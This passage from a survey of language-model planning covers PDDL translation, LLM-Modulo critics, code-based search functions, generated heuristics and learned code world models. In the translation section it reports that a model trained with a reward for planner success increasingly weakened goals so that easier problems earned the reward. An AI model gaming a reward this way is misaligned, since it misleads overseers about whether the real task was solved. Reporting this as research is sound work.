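3. A format critic checks that the software can read it.
4. If so, the other critics test it against the constraints.
5. Any critic that finds an error sends a report to a controller.
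6. The controller merges the reports into a new prompt, together with the original problem and the failed plan, and the loop returns to step 2.
7. If every critic passes the plan, the system returns it.

The loop also ends without an answer after a set number of rounds. For a trip through several European cities, one critic checks the number of days in each city, another checks that the flights exist, and a third checks that the traveller is in the right place for each event.

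In Blocksworld, feedback from VAL raised GPT-4's success rate to 82% within 15 rounds, and in Logistics to 70%. With misleading names in Blocksworld, it reached only about 10%. Gundawar and colleagues tested four scheduling tasks with a limit of ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, LLM-Modulo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (full itineraries) | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
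| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own grading programs. The direct scores are for a single attempt, while LLM-Modulo gets up to ten, with feedback from the grader on whether each is right. Some of the gain must therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism. Such graders aren't available for most real problems, although the researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo could write equally good critics if someone fixed small errors in the code.

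Kambhampati and colleagues point out that LLM-Modulo is sound if its hard critics are sound, but its completeness depends on whether the language model ever generates a correct answer. On trip-planning problems with ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 of 200 directly and only 15 with LLM-Modulo.

Guan and colleagues tested both designs with the same corrected domain files, so the results can be compared directly. With up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of the Logistics tasks, about half and a third as many, respectively, as Fast Downward. GPT-4 often repeated the same plan despite the feedback.

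But GPT-4 followed some instructions that the planner could not represent. When a user asked for a fork first and then a plate, GPT-4's plans followed that order, which the existing predicates could not express. The planner's plans also sometimes included odd but legal actions, such as leaving a knife on the toaster.

### Can language models plan by themselves?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't reliably assemble or verify a plan. They describe the models as approximate sources of knowledge that can suggest plans, draft rules and translate between formats. They argue that a model can't be reasoning properly about problems that may take arbitrarily long to decide, because it spends a fixed amount of time on each token, however hard the question is. They also point to the low PlanBench scores of the time, the further drop when names were disguised, and the experiments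 in which models failed to check their own answers.

They think other researchers credited models with planning ability because they mistook general knowledge about plans for plans that work. A model can easily list what a wedding involves, but an executable plan must also handle interactions between steps, such as the caterers needing the hall while the florist is still using it. When the researchers removed such interactions from their test problems, the models' plans improved.

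Kambhampati and colleagues, who proposed LLM-Modulo, agree that an existing planner is far more efficient when it can handle the problem. They object to using language models only as translators, as LLM+P does, because the system can then accept only problems that its planner can handle. In planning a NASA mission, for example, different people and programs each check one aspect of the plan, and no single formal model covers everything.

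Later results have made the claim that language models can't plan outdated. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models could compete with the best classical planners on new problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did nearly perfectly on PlanBench without a classical planner. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) had already reported in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that a better prompting method, AoT+, let models outperform earlier methods and human baselines without outside feedback.

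The argument from fixed computation per token is also weak when applied to reasoning models, which can write more tokens for harder problems. Bohnet and colleagues observed this in Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning grew in proportion to plan length.

An outside checker is useful even when a model plans well. If 97% of a model's plans are right, the model still gives the user no way to tell which 3% are wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues took this view in their study of o1, describing reasoning models as much better but still fallible generators for LLM-Modulo.

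### A valid plan for the wrong problem

An outside validator doesn't catch a translation error if it reads the same faulty file as the planner. If the model leaves "b4 on b1" out of the goal in the five-block example, Fast Downward will return a ten-action plan that leaves b4 on the table, and VAL will confirm that the plan reaches the goal in the file.

LLM-Modulo has the same weakness, since a critic can only test a plan against the critic's own rules. If VAL used GPT-4's uncorrected rule for picking up objects, it would accept a plan to pull the bottom plate out of a stack.

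Some translation errors are easy to notice. The unconnected tiles in Floortile made the problem impossible, so the planner returned nothing. Errors that make the problem easier, such as a missing goal or precondition, are more dangerous because the system then reports success.

Detecting them automatically is difficult because many different files can describe the same problem. With only two blocks, the goal "b1 on b2" implies that b1 is clear, b2 is on the table and the hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts means the same as one that lists only the first. To compare two files, Zuo and colleagues first add to each goal every fact that must hold whenever that goal is reached. They then turn both problems into graphs, with a node for each object and each fact, and check whether the graphs match, ignoring the objects' names. The method requires a correct reference file and some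 code written for each domain.

In 2024, 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem files were solvable, a good result by the usual standards, but only 24.8% matched the reference. Some mismatches were technicalities, because models often declared object types that the domain file didn't use.

### How faithful the translations are now

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. The models received a correct domain file and had to write the problem file, with up to two rounds of repair. The system accepted a file if it was well formed, the planner found a plan, VAL confirmed the plan, and a language model judged the file faithful to the description.

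The table compares the share of files that the system accepted with the share that matched the reference. The "simple" problems come from the *Planetarium* dataset, and a file for one of these can match even if it writes the same problem in a different way. The other problems involve time or quantities such as fuel, and a file must have the same facts and the same quantity to optimise as the reference to match. The prompts contained no solved examples.

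| Model | Simple: accepted | Simple: equivalent | Time or quantities: accepted | Time or quantities: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

Translating simple problems is close to solved for strong models. Still, 4 of the 59 files GPT-5.5 wrote passed every check but described a different problem. A faithful file can fail the exact comparison because it words the problem differently, so the low figures in the last column don't show that three quarters or more of the translations were wrong.

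The language model that judged faithfulness was an unreliable substitute for a reference file. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 cases by hand and agreed with its verdict in only 13. Three of the 12 files it accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful. Repairing files with its feedback could also make them worse. In one set of problems, repair raised GPT-4.1 mini's acceptance rate from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

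Translation is harder when the model must also write the rules. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often PDDL that led to a plan did not match the original task. For LLM+P with GPT-4o, this happened 20.4% of the time. About a third of these cases had wrong action definitions, and nearly a third had a weakened goal.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a reward whenever the planner found a plan. Drift rose to 35.7%, and weakened goals became the most common type because easier problems earn the reward more often. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict whether the planner would succeed and to repair its own failed files. Drift fell to 6.4%, and the share of tasks solved faithfully rose from 25.6% to 66.3%. It isn't obvious why this worked so well, because the extra training also relied on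 the planner's results, not on human judgement of whether the PDDL matched the task.

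## Writing the search problem as code

A language model can write a problem's rules for a search program in an ordinary programming language instead of PDDL. Cao and colleagues consider model-written PDDL less reliable and harder to evaluate than model-written code. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) ask a model for just two Python functions, a successor function and a goal test that decides whether a state is a solution. A textbook search algorithm then uses them to solve any number of problems of that kind without calling the model again.

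### Two functions for the Game of 24

For the Game of 24, the prompt explains the rules in a few sentences, defines a state as a list of up to four numbers, and asks for the code. Functions like these are enough:

```
from itertools import combinations

def successors(state):
    result = []
    for i, j in combinations(range(len(state)), 2):
        a, b = state[i], state[j]
        rest = [x for k, x in enumerate(state) if k not in (i, j)]
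        values = [a + b, a * b, a - b, b - a]
        if b != 0: values.append(a / b)
        if a != 0: values.append(b / a)
        result += [rest + [v] for v in values]
    return result

def is_goal(state):
    return state == [24]
```

The loop goes through every pair of numbers, combines the pair in up to six ways, and puts each result back with the unused numbers. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the pair 9 and 13 gives 22, 117, −4, 4, 9/13 and 13/9. Putting the result 4 back with the unused 4 and 10 gives the new state 4, 4 and 10. The search then reaches 24 in two more steps, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

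This loop produces the game's full tree of at most 4,573 states, of which 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 are possible endings. The code that GPT-4 wrote for Katz and colleagues is almost the same, but it keeps only the positive difference of each pair, which reduces the tree to at most 2,731 states. The function is strictly incomplete because it omits legal moves such as 4 − 6 = −2. Every solvable game remains solvable, since a player can always avoid negative numbers, for example by writing 10 − (6 − 4) instead of 10 + (4 − 6).

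Rounding is a more serious problem. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but ordinary Python division gives 23.99999999999999. A goal test that requires exactly 24 rejects this result, so the search finds no solution. Storing the starting numbers as exact fractions, which Python supports, avoids the problem.

### Results on four kinds of problem

Katz and colleagues ran the procedure five times for each of four tasks that earlier researchers had used to test tree searches. A person reviewed GPT-4's code and pointed out errors until both functions worked. The table shows the average number of requests needed and how long the five versions took on the whole set.

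| Task | Problems | Requests to GPT-4 | Time to solve the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
| 5 by 5 crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

All versions scored 100% on all four tasks. For comparison, Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of its 100 games. In PrOntoQA, a state is the set of facts known so far, and each action applies an if-then rule that adds a fact. The search first tries to derive the statement in question and, if that fails, its opposite. The path it finds is a proof. RAP answered 94.2% of these questions correctly, but only 78.8% of its proofs were right.

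The 100% on the Game of 24 includes one game that every version reported as unsolvable, which Katz and colleagues count as the correct answer. That result may well come from a rounding error like the one above, because the games come from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, so each should have a solution.

The crossword result is not comparable with that of Tree of Thoughts, because Katz and colleagues gave the search ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, whereas GPT-4 had to think of the words itself in the earlier test. The search space was still large, with 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) combinations, since each of the ten clues can be unanswered or have one of ten answers.

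### The case against calling the model during the search

Katz and colleagues object to tree searches such as Tree of Thoughts and RAP on three grounds. The first is soundness, since nothing guarantees that the successors a language model generates are legal. The system therefore needs a formal check on every successor. But a program that can recognise illegal moves can often generate the legal ones too. On the grid with the locked door, for example, it could try all five actions in each state and keep those that pass. The search then needs the model only to write that program.

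The second is completeness. Designers limit a tree search to a few thoughts per state, a few states per level or a few rounds, mainly because every extra state requires more model calls. A successor function runs in a fraction of a millisecond, so the search can examine every state.

The third is the number of model calls required. Katz and colleagues estimated how many each method would need if all used the same modest settings, such as five successors per state. The first three rows of this table show their totals divided by the number of problems.

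| Method | Game of 24 | Crosswords | Blocksworld | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, per problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts, per problem | 75 | 250 | 400 | 150 |
| RAP, per problem | 180 | 600 | 960 | 360 |
| Thought of Search, for the whole set | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Running RAP on all 5,884 problems would take about 2.2 million calls and cost about $14,000 at 2024 prices. These are rough estimates, and most of the call counts are probably too low because Katz and colleagues deliberately chose small values for the settings.

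Katz and colleagues also blame the low accuracy of tree searches on how little they explore. They estimate that Tree of Thoughts visits 1.6% of the states in a Game of 24, while their own search visits 27%. This explanation is less convincing, because tree searches rate states in order to find a solution without visiting most of them, and visiting so few hurts accuracy only if the ratings are poor.

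### AutoToS: unit tests instead of a reviewer

Thought of Search depends on a person who can read code. In Blocksworld, for example, GPT-4 often made a "shallow" copy of a state before changing it. Such a copy shares its inner lists with the original, so moving a block in the new state also moves it in the old one. A programmer spots this bug quickly, but someone who only knows the puzzle may miss it.

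Cao and colleagues replaced the reviewer with unit tests, which are small automatic checks on cases with known answers. Their system, AutoToS, works in four steps:

1. The model writes the successor function and the goal test.
2. The software runs the goal test on a few known states. In the Game of 24, the list [24] should pass and [24, 1] should fail, because one number is still unused.
3. It runs a breadth-first search on a few example problems and watches for errors. A function fails if it takes longer than a second or changes the state it was given. An optional check also looks for obviously illegal successors, such as a list that is not exactly one number shorter than the list before it.
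4. It checks whether the successor function finds certain known successors. From 6 and 4, these include 24, 2 and −2.

When a test fails, the software sends the model the state that caused the failure and asks it to explain the mistake before correcting the code. The software calls the model up to ten times per function. The fourth step is stricter than necessary, because GPT-4's earlier function, which left out −2, would fail it despite its good results.

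In one typical error, programs written by some models removed the two chosen numbers by value instead of by position, which fails when a number is repeated. When such a program adds 1 and 4 in the list 1, 1, 4, 6, it removes both ones and continues with 6 and 5. The length check catches this immediately.

The next table shows the average accuracy of GPT-4o's code over five trials, with the optional check on, and the total number of model calls. The minimum is two calls, one for each function. The last column gives the number of calls GPT-4 needed with a human reviewer.

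| Task | First code | After step 3 | After step 4 | Calls | Calls with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 90% | 100% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Crosswords | 40% | 60% | 100% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 93% | 2.2 | not tested |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The paper reports 100% accuracy on all five tasks, but only for the best of five trials. Averages were sometimes much lower. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 86% in Blocksworld and 73% in Sokoban, and GPT-4o-mini never got above 83% in Blocksworld. The Sokoban test had only 11 levels, which a classical planner could solve by blind search in under five seconds. Still, these are models from 2024, and the smaller ones improved most. GPT-4o-mini's Sokoban code solved none of the levels at first and 97% of them after all the tests.

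Passing every unit test doesn't prove that the code is right. In one Sokoban trial without the optional check, Llama 3.1 70B's code looked at whether a cell was a wall but not whether it already held a box. The worker could therefore walk through boxes and push them into each other. The code passed all the unit tests but produced no valid solutions.

An outside validator can reject invalid plans like these. A missing action that no test covers is harder to detect, because the search returns no plan for some solvable problems, leaving the validator nothing to check.

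### Code that guides the search

Breadth-first search is called blind because it uses no information about which states are closer to the goal. It works for the Game of 24, but not for much larger problems. Four starting numbers give 4,573 states, five give 274,381, and six give almost 25 million. Cao, Katz and colleagues note on the project page for *Thought of Search* that about 32 numbers would give more states than there are particles in the known universe.

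Classical planners handle large problems with a heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Most planners use general heuristics that work for any PDDL file. A heuristic written for one domain can be much better, but someone has to write it.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, use language models to write heuristics as Python functions. Their prompt contains the PDDL domain file, a small and a large example problem, finished heuristics for two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They send the same prompt 25 times, at a temperature high enough to produce 25 different functions.

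The next step is a simple competition. Each function guides a search on 99 training problems, with five minutes for each, and the one that solves the most problems wins. If two functions tie, the faster one wins. A problem solved in t seconds scores

1 − log(t) / log(300)

so that a search of ten seconds scores about 0.6 and one of 300 seconds scores 0. Anything under a second scores 1. The winner then has to solve 90 new problems from the same domain, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, the training problems have up to 29 blocks and the test problems up to 488.

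The table compares blind search, the widely used FF heuristic, and the winning functions from two language models. All ran in Pyperplan, a planner written in Python. Each domain has 90 test problems.

| Domain | Blind search | FF heuristic | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 35 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 32 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 30 | 74 | 90 | 90 |
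| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 42 | 59 |
| Total (of 720) | 120 | 243 | 296 | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's functions solved 130 more problems than the FF heuristic, and most of the difference came from Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport. In Spanner, the agent walks down a corridor, can't turn back, and needs a new spanner for every nut. The FF heuristic estimates distance by solving an easier problem in which actions never make a fact false. Spanners never wear out in that version, so one seems enough for all the nuts, and the shortage appears only after the agent has passed the spanners it needed. A function written for this domain can avoid the problem by counting spanners.

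In Sokoban, by contrast, neither model's function beat the FF heuristic, and both solved only a few more levels than blind search. Knowing the domain doesn't help much if nobody has a good way to estimate the distance to the goal.

The method was also cheap, costing about $0.77 per domain for R1 and roughly $7 for all the experiments. Corrêa and colleagues report that the generated functions also beat the FF heuristic in Fast Downward, even though Fast Downward's C++ code is much faster than Pyperplan. In principle, a model could write C++ heuristics too, so the results probably understate what the approach can do.

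Mistakes in a heuristic are less dangerous than mistakes in a successor function. A bad estimate can slow the search or keep it from finishing in time, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still applies actions according to the PDDL rules. Writing heuristics therefore suits a model that is often but not always right. The selection step discarded the 8.5% of R1's functions that crashed on every training problem.

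### Planning without PDDL

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) describe each problem with a start state, a successor function and a goal test instead of using PDDL, and have a language model write the heuristic. They use Rust, whose compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run. People wrote the successor functions and goal tests because the researchers didn't consider language models reliable enough to write them.

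They tested the method on 360 competition problems that involve numbers, such as amounts of fuel or money. These problems can have infinitely many states because numbers can grow without limit. Blind search solved only 34 in the ten minutes allowed for each. The search solved 207 when it used the first heuristic from GPT-4.1 that compiled. The best standard planner with a single heuristic solved 217.

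Using ten of GPT-4.1's heuristics raised its total to 247 problems, but a combination of six existing methods solved 295. Each total has a somewhat unfair advantage, since the first comes from ten heuristics rather than one, and the researchers chose the six methods by their results on the same problems. The reasoning models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than GPT-4.1, solving 220 and 225 problems with ten heuristics each.

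The main advantage of this approach is that code can express rules that are hard to write in PDDL. In one test, the program does arithmetic on a few integers until it produces a twin prime (a prime number two away from another prime) above a certain size. A few lines of code can check this condition, but it's hard to write as a list of facts. In another test, Pacman has to clear a maze while ghosts move by fixed rules and power-ups temporarily change what happens when he meets a ghost. GPT-4.1's ten heuristics solved 18 of 20 twin-prime problems and 16 of 20 Pacman problems. A simple human-written heuristic solved 20 and 14, so the gain came mostly from being able to express the problem in code.

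### Programs that need no search

Some domains, such as Blocksworld, have a general rule that solves every problem. A program that applies such a rule is called a generalised policy. It takes a state and returns the next action, and the software runs it repeatedly until the goal is reached. In 2023, Silver and colleagues had GPT-4 write these programs in Python and gave it feedback on example problems that its program failed to solve. Katz and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for Thought of Search, which extends the idea to problems that need search.

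Policies can be much faster than a search, but a faulty one might choose illegal actions. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* describes software that checks each action against those the PDDL rules allow in the current state before carrying it out. If the action isn't allowed, or the policy crashes, the software picks a random legal action instead. Any plan it returns is valid because every action is legal and a run succeeds only if it reaches a goal.

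This guarantee does not ensure that the policy finds a plan. A program that always crashed would also be sound in this sense, because the software would then make random moves. In Blocksworld, a random move wastes time but the robot can always undo it, whereas in Sokoban it could push a box into a corner and make the level unsolvable.

To make the method complete, the software can combine the policy with a heuristic search. The search alternates between two queues. One holds the states that the policy suggests, and the other holds all the successors found so far, ordered by the heuristic. A good policy leads the search to the goal quickly, but even with a poor one, the second queue eventually covers every reachable state, as long as there are finitely many.

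In tests on ten competition domains, policies were faster on simple problems, while heuristic search solved more of the complex ones. Overall, the system solved more problems than the leading classical planners did within the same limits. It sometimes did even better when the PDDL files used meaningless symbols, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". Early tests with disguised Blocksworld problems found the opposite. One possible reason is that a model writing a program has to work out the rules only once, rather than track them through a long plan, although the researchers say they need more experiments to draw conclusions.

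### Rules that someone has to know

All of these methods start from a correct description of the problem. AutoToS also needs someone to define the state format and provide the tests. It covers only problems in which every action has one fixed result and the solver can see the whole state. Writing the tests takes little programming skill, but it requires knowing the right answers.

The goal must also be something a program can check. Sharon distinguishes tasks where code can verify the answer, such as the Game of 24, from tasks where a language model must judge it. For a piece of writing, the goal test is often a minimum score from the model, and the same text may pass one time and fail the next. Tree of Thoughts can still be useful there because it doesn't need a formal definition of a good paragraph.

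These methods can't solve even a puzzle with simple, fixed rules if the rules aren't provided. The model then has to infer the successor function from its observations, with no ready-made tests for detecting errors in it.

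## Learning an executable world model from observed moves

When the rules aren't given, a record of past moves can replace unit tests. The agent acts, the software records what happened, and the language model writes a program that must reproduce the record. A planner can then search with this executable world model as it would with a successor function written from known rules.

### Two programs that fit the same moves

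The record is a set D of triples (s, a, s′), each containing a state, an action and the state that followed. The task is to find a program T̂ with

T̂(s, a) = s′ for every triple in D

A lookup table of the recorded moves would meet this requirement, but a planner could not use it because it has no entries for other states. The program therefore needs rules that also cover new states.

Take the 3 by 3 grid again, and suppose the agent doesn't know what keys and doors do. A move that isn't possible leaves everything as it was. The agent tries three moves:

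| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, no key | East | Bottom middle, no key |
| Bottom middle, no key | East | Bottom middle, no key |
| Bottom middle, no key | North | Centre, no key |

On the second move, the agent bumped into the door. Two programs that differ in one line can explain this:

```
# Program A: the doorway opens for an agent with the key
if target == DOOR and not has_key: return state

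# Program B: the doorway is a wall
if target == DOOR: return state
```

Both programs reproduce all three recorded moves. If an agent in the bottom middle cell has the key and tries to move east, program A predicts that it enters the doorway, and program B predicts that it stays where it is. Checking the programs against the record again can't show which prediction is correct.

With program A, a planner finds a seven-action plan from the centre cell that fetches the key and goes to the door. With program B, it finds no plan, so the agent has no reason to try the one move that would show B to be wrong.

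### WorldCoder and the optimism condition

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) makes this difference part of the definition of a good world model. In RAP, a language model predicts each next state during the search, whereas in WorldCoder it writes the simulator once and repairs it when necessary. The language model also writes a reward function R̂, because the agent may not know exactly what counts as success.

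The two functions must satisfy two conditions. They have to fit the data, which here includes the recorded rewards, and they have to be optimistic. Optimism means that some sequence of actions a₁, …, a_ℓ leads from the start state s₀ to a reward, according to the program itself:

sᵢ = T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i, and R̂(s_ℓ₋₁, a_ℓ, s_ℓ) > 0

Program B fails this condition and program A passes. An optimistic program can still be wrong, but the agent tends to expose the mistake by acting on it. For example, a program in which the door opens at the third push also fits the record and includes a route to the goal. The agent would push twice more, the door would stay shut, and the new record would rule this program out.

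WorldCoder works as follows:

1. The agent explores at random for at least ten actions.
2. GPT-4 reads a random sample of the record and writes the transition and reward functions.
3. The software checks both conditions. If the program mispredicts some recorded moves, GPT-4 receives those moves and repairs the code.
4. A planner searches the program for a route to reward, and the agent takes the next action. In 5% of cases it takes a random action instead.
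5. The software adds the result to the record and returns to step 3 if either condition no longer holds.

Repairs produce many versions of the program. When choosing which one to repair next, the software favours versions that explain more of the record and versions it has rarely repaired. This compromise is similar to the UCT rule in Monte Carlo tree search.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the process with a task from Minigrid, a collection of small grid games, in which the agent must pick up a box behind a locked door. Through random exploration, the agent learned only how to turn. GPT-4 then proposed that "move forward" moves the agent one cell, but left out the lock, so the agent walked into the door. GPT-4 next proposed that the agent picks up objects by standing on them, so the agent tried to step onto the key and failed. After another repair, the agent picked up the key from the neighbouring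 cell and opened the door. It then tried to lift the box while still holding the key, and learned from the failure to drop the key first.

All this took no more than 100 actions, whereas PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had not learned the task after 300 million. WorldCoder also failed without the optimism condition, because random exploration almost never produced a reward.

Tang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal:

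D × (K + 1)

D is the diameter of the environment, the largest number of actions that a shortest path between two states can take. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out a program that all the others allow. With D = 10 and K = 5, the bound is 60 actions. The argument is that a plan in an optimistic model either reaches the goal or produces a wrong prediction, and at most K wrong predictions are possible. But the proof assumes that no planned route is longer than D, which can be false if the program is missing a shortcut. The formula is more useful for understanding why the method needs so little data than for predicting an exact number of actions.

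In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a usable model from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data surely included Sokoban, but it solved only about 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves directly. The researchers also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned this rule too. Building the model cost about $15, after which the agent could play without further calls to GPT-4. The agent still couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes because its planner was too weak.

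These comparisons with reinforcement learning are somewhat uneven. WorldCoder receives a list of objects with names such as "door" and "key", and GPT-4 has already learned from its training text what such objects usually do. PPO has to learn everything from rewards.

### GIF-MCTS: searching over edits to the program

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, start from a written description of the environment and a fixed set of recordings, usually ten episodes. Half come from random play and half from moderately good play. Their method, GIF-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to find the program itself, so each node of the tree is a version of the code. The search can make three kinds of edit:

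- "Generate" keeps the first lines of a program and has the language model write a new continuation.
- "Improve" shows the model a wrong prediction along with the correct result, and asks it to explain and correct the logic.
- "Fix" shows the model an error message from a program that doesn't run.

A program's score is the share of recorded next states, rewards and endings that it predicts correctly. A program that crashes would score zero, and the search would abandon it even if the only problem were a typing error. GIF-MCTS therefore gives it a temporary score and allows up to three attempts to fix it.

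The researchers call the resulting programs Code World Models. Meta's *CWM* (2025) has a similar name, but it is a language model trained on records of running code to predict what code will do.

They tested the method on 18 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the programs, with ten calls per task. A return of 0 in this table means planning with the program was no better than acting at random, and 1 means it was as good as planning with the true simulator.

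| Tasks | Method | Correct predictions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actions, such as left or right | GIF-MCTS | 91% | 0.81 |
| Separate actions, such as left or right | WorldCoder | 87% | 0.79 |
| Continuous actions, such as forces | GIF-MCTS | 40% | 0.26 |
| Continuous actions, such as forces | WorldCoder | 24% | 0.20 |

The difference in the first two rows is within the margin of error, and the WorldCoder results come from a reimplementation of its repair procedure. Both methods did badly on continuous tasks, where the program has to reproduce the physics of a moving body.

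Small errors can make a world model useless. In a simplified fantasy game about fighting monsters, GIF-MCTS with 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo produced a perfect program and a return of 1.00. With ten calls, 71% of the predictions were correct and the return was only 0.31. A WorldCoder program with 64% correct predictions did no better than random play. Dainese and colleagues found that the programs often got the end of an episode wrong. Each episode ends only once, so final moves are rare in the record, but they usually carry the reward the planner searches for.

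Accurate programs were also between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times faster than a language model at predicting the same step.

### From a rulebook to a game-playing program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). Their system gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in plain English and recordings of five games played with random moves. Gemini then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, applies a move, and determines the payoffs and whether the game is over. The program treats dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player called "chance", so the rest of it can be deterministic.

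The software converts every recorded move into unit tests and sends error messages back to Gemini until all tests pass or it has called Gemini 500 times. Generalised chess, one of four games the researchers invented, took about five calls. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulated games in the resulting program before each move, without calling Gemini.

In the next table, the search program plays against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the same rules and recordings but chooses its moves directly. The search program played 100 games in each seat.

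| Game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

A player forfeits by failing to give a legal move in time, and the arena doesn't show players which moves are legal. The backgammon result therefore shows only that Gemini couldn't produce legal moves. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence of how well it plays, because almost all of those games ran to the end. Newer models probably forfeit less often, but search still has an advantage. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the Connect Four comparison with OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family, and search in the generated program won 29 to 1.

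In a card game, the player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so the search can't start its simulation from a single known state. Suppose a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and you hold the king. Your opponent has either the jack or the queen, so the search should simulate both cases.

Lehrach and colleagues have Gemini write an inference function for this purpose. The function takes everything one player has seen and generates a complete history of the game, including the hidden deals, that could have led to these observations. The software tests the function by replaying the generated history in the world model and checking that the player would have seen the same things. Passing shows that a history is possible, but not how likely it is. For example, a poker opponent who has just raised may be more likely to hold the queen, but the tests don't check whether the function accounts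 for this.

In the easier setting, the recordings reveal all the hidden cards after the game. In the harder one, they never reveal them, so the software can only check that the inference function and the world model together reproduce the visible observations. On new games of Bargaining, in which two players divide a set of items, the inference function passed all the tests in the easier setting and 67% of them in the harder one.

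Even with the cards revealed, the results were more mixed than in the other games. The system clearly beat Gemini at Bargaining and at Quadranto, an invented game. At Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, it came out ahead in one seat and roughly even in the other. It lost 118 of 200 games of Hand of War, another invented game, and 50 of those losses were forfeits.

Gin rummy, with its complicated scoring, was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong. A player that searched with this program beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. The same player forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the real game code.

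### Many small programs for Atari games

A single program becomes harder to repair as the environment gets more complicated, because a change that fixes one prediction can break another. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hundreds of short programs, each covering one regularity. One program might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the player presses "left", and another might cover what happens when the player touches a skull.

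The software treats each program as a probability distribution that puts most of its weight on the predicted value and a little on the others. It then multiplies the distributions:

p(o) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o)^θᵢ

Here o is the next observation, pᵢ(o) is the probability that program i assigns to it, and θᵢ is the weight of that program. Suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall, and only speeds of −2 and 0 are possible. The first program assigns −2 a probability of 0.9, and a program about walls assigns 0 a probability of 0.9. If the weights are 1 and 2, speed −2 scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and speed 0 scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, the combined model gives a 90% chance that the player does not move.

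The software fits the weights to the recorded moves and deletes programs whose weight is close to zero. This can remove the language model's wrong guesses without anyone repairing them.

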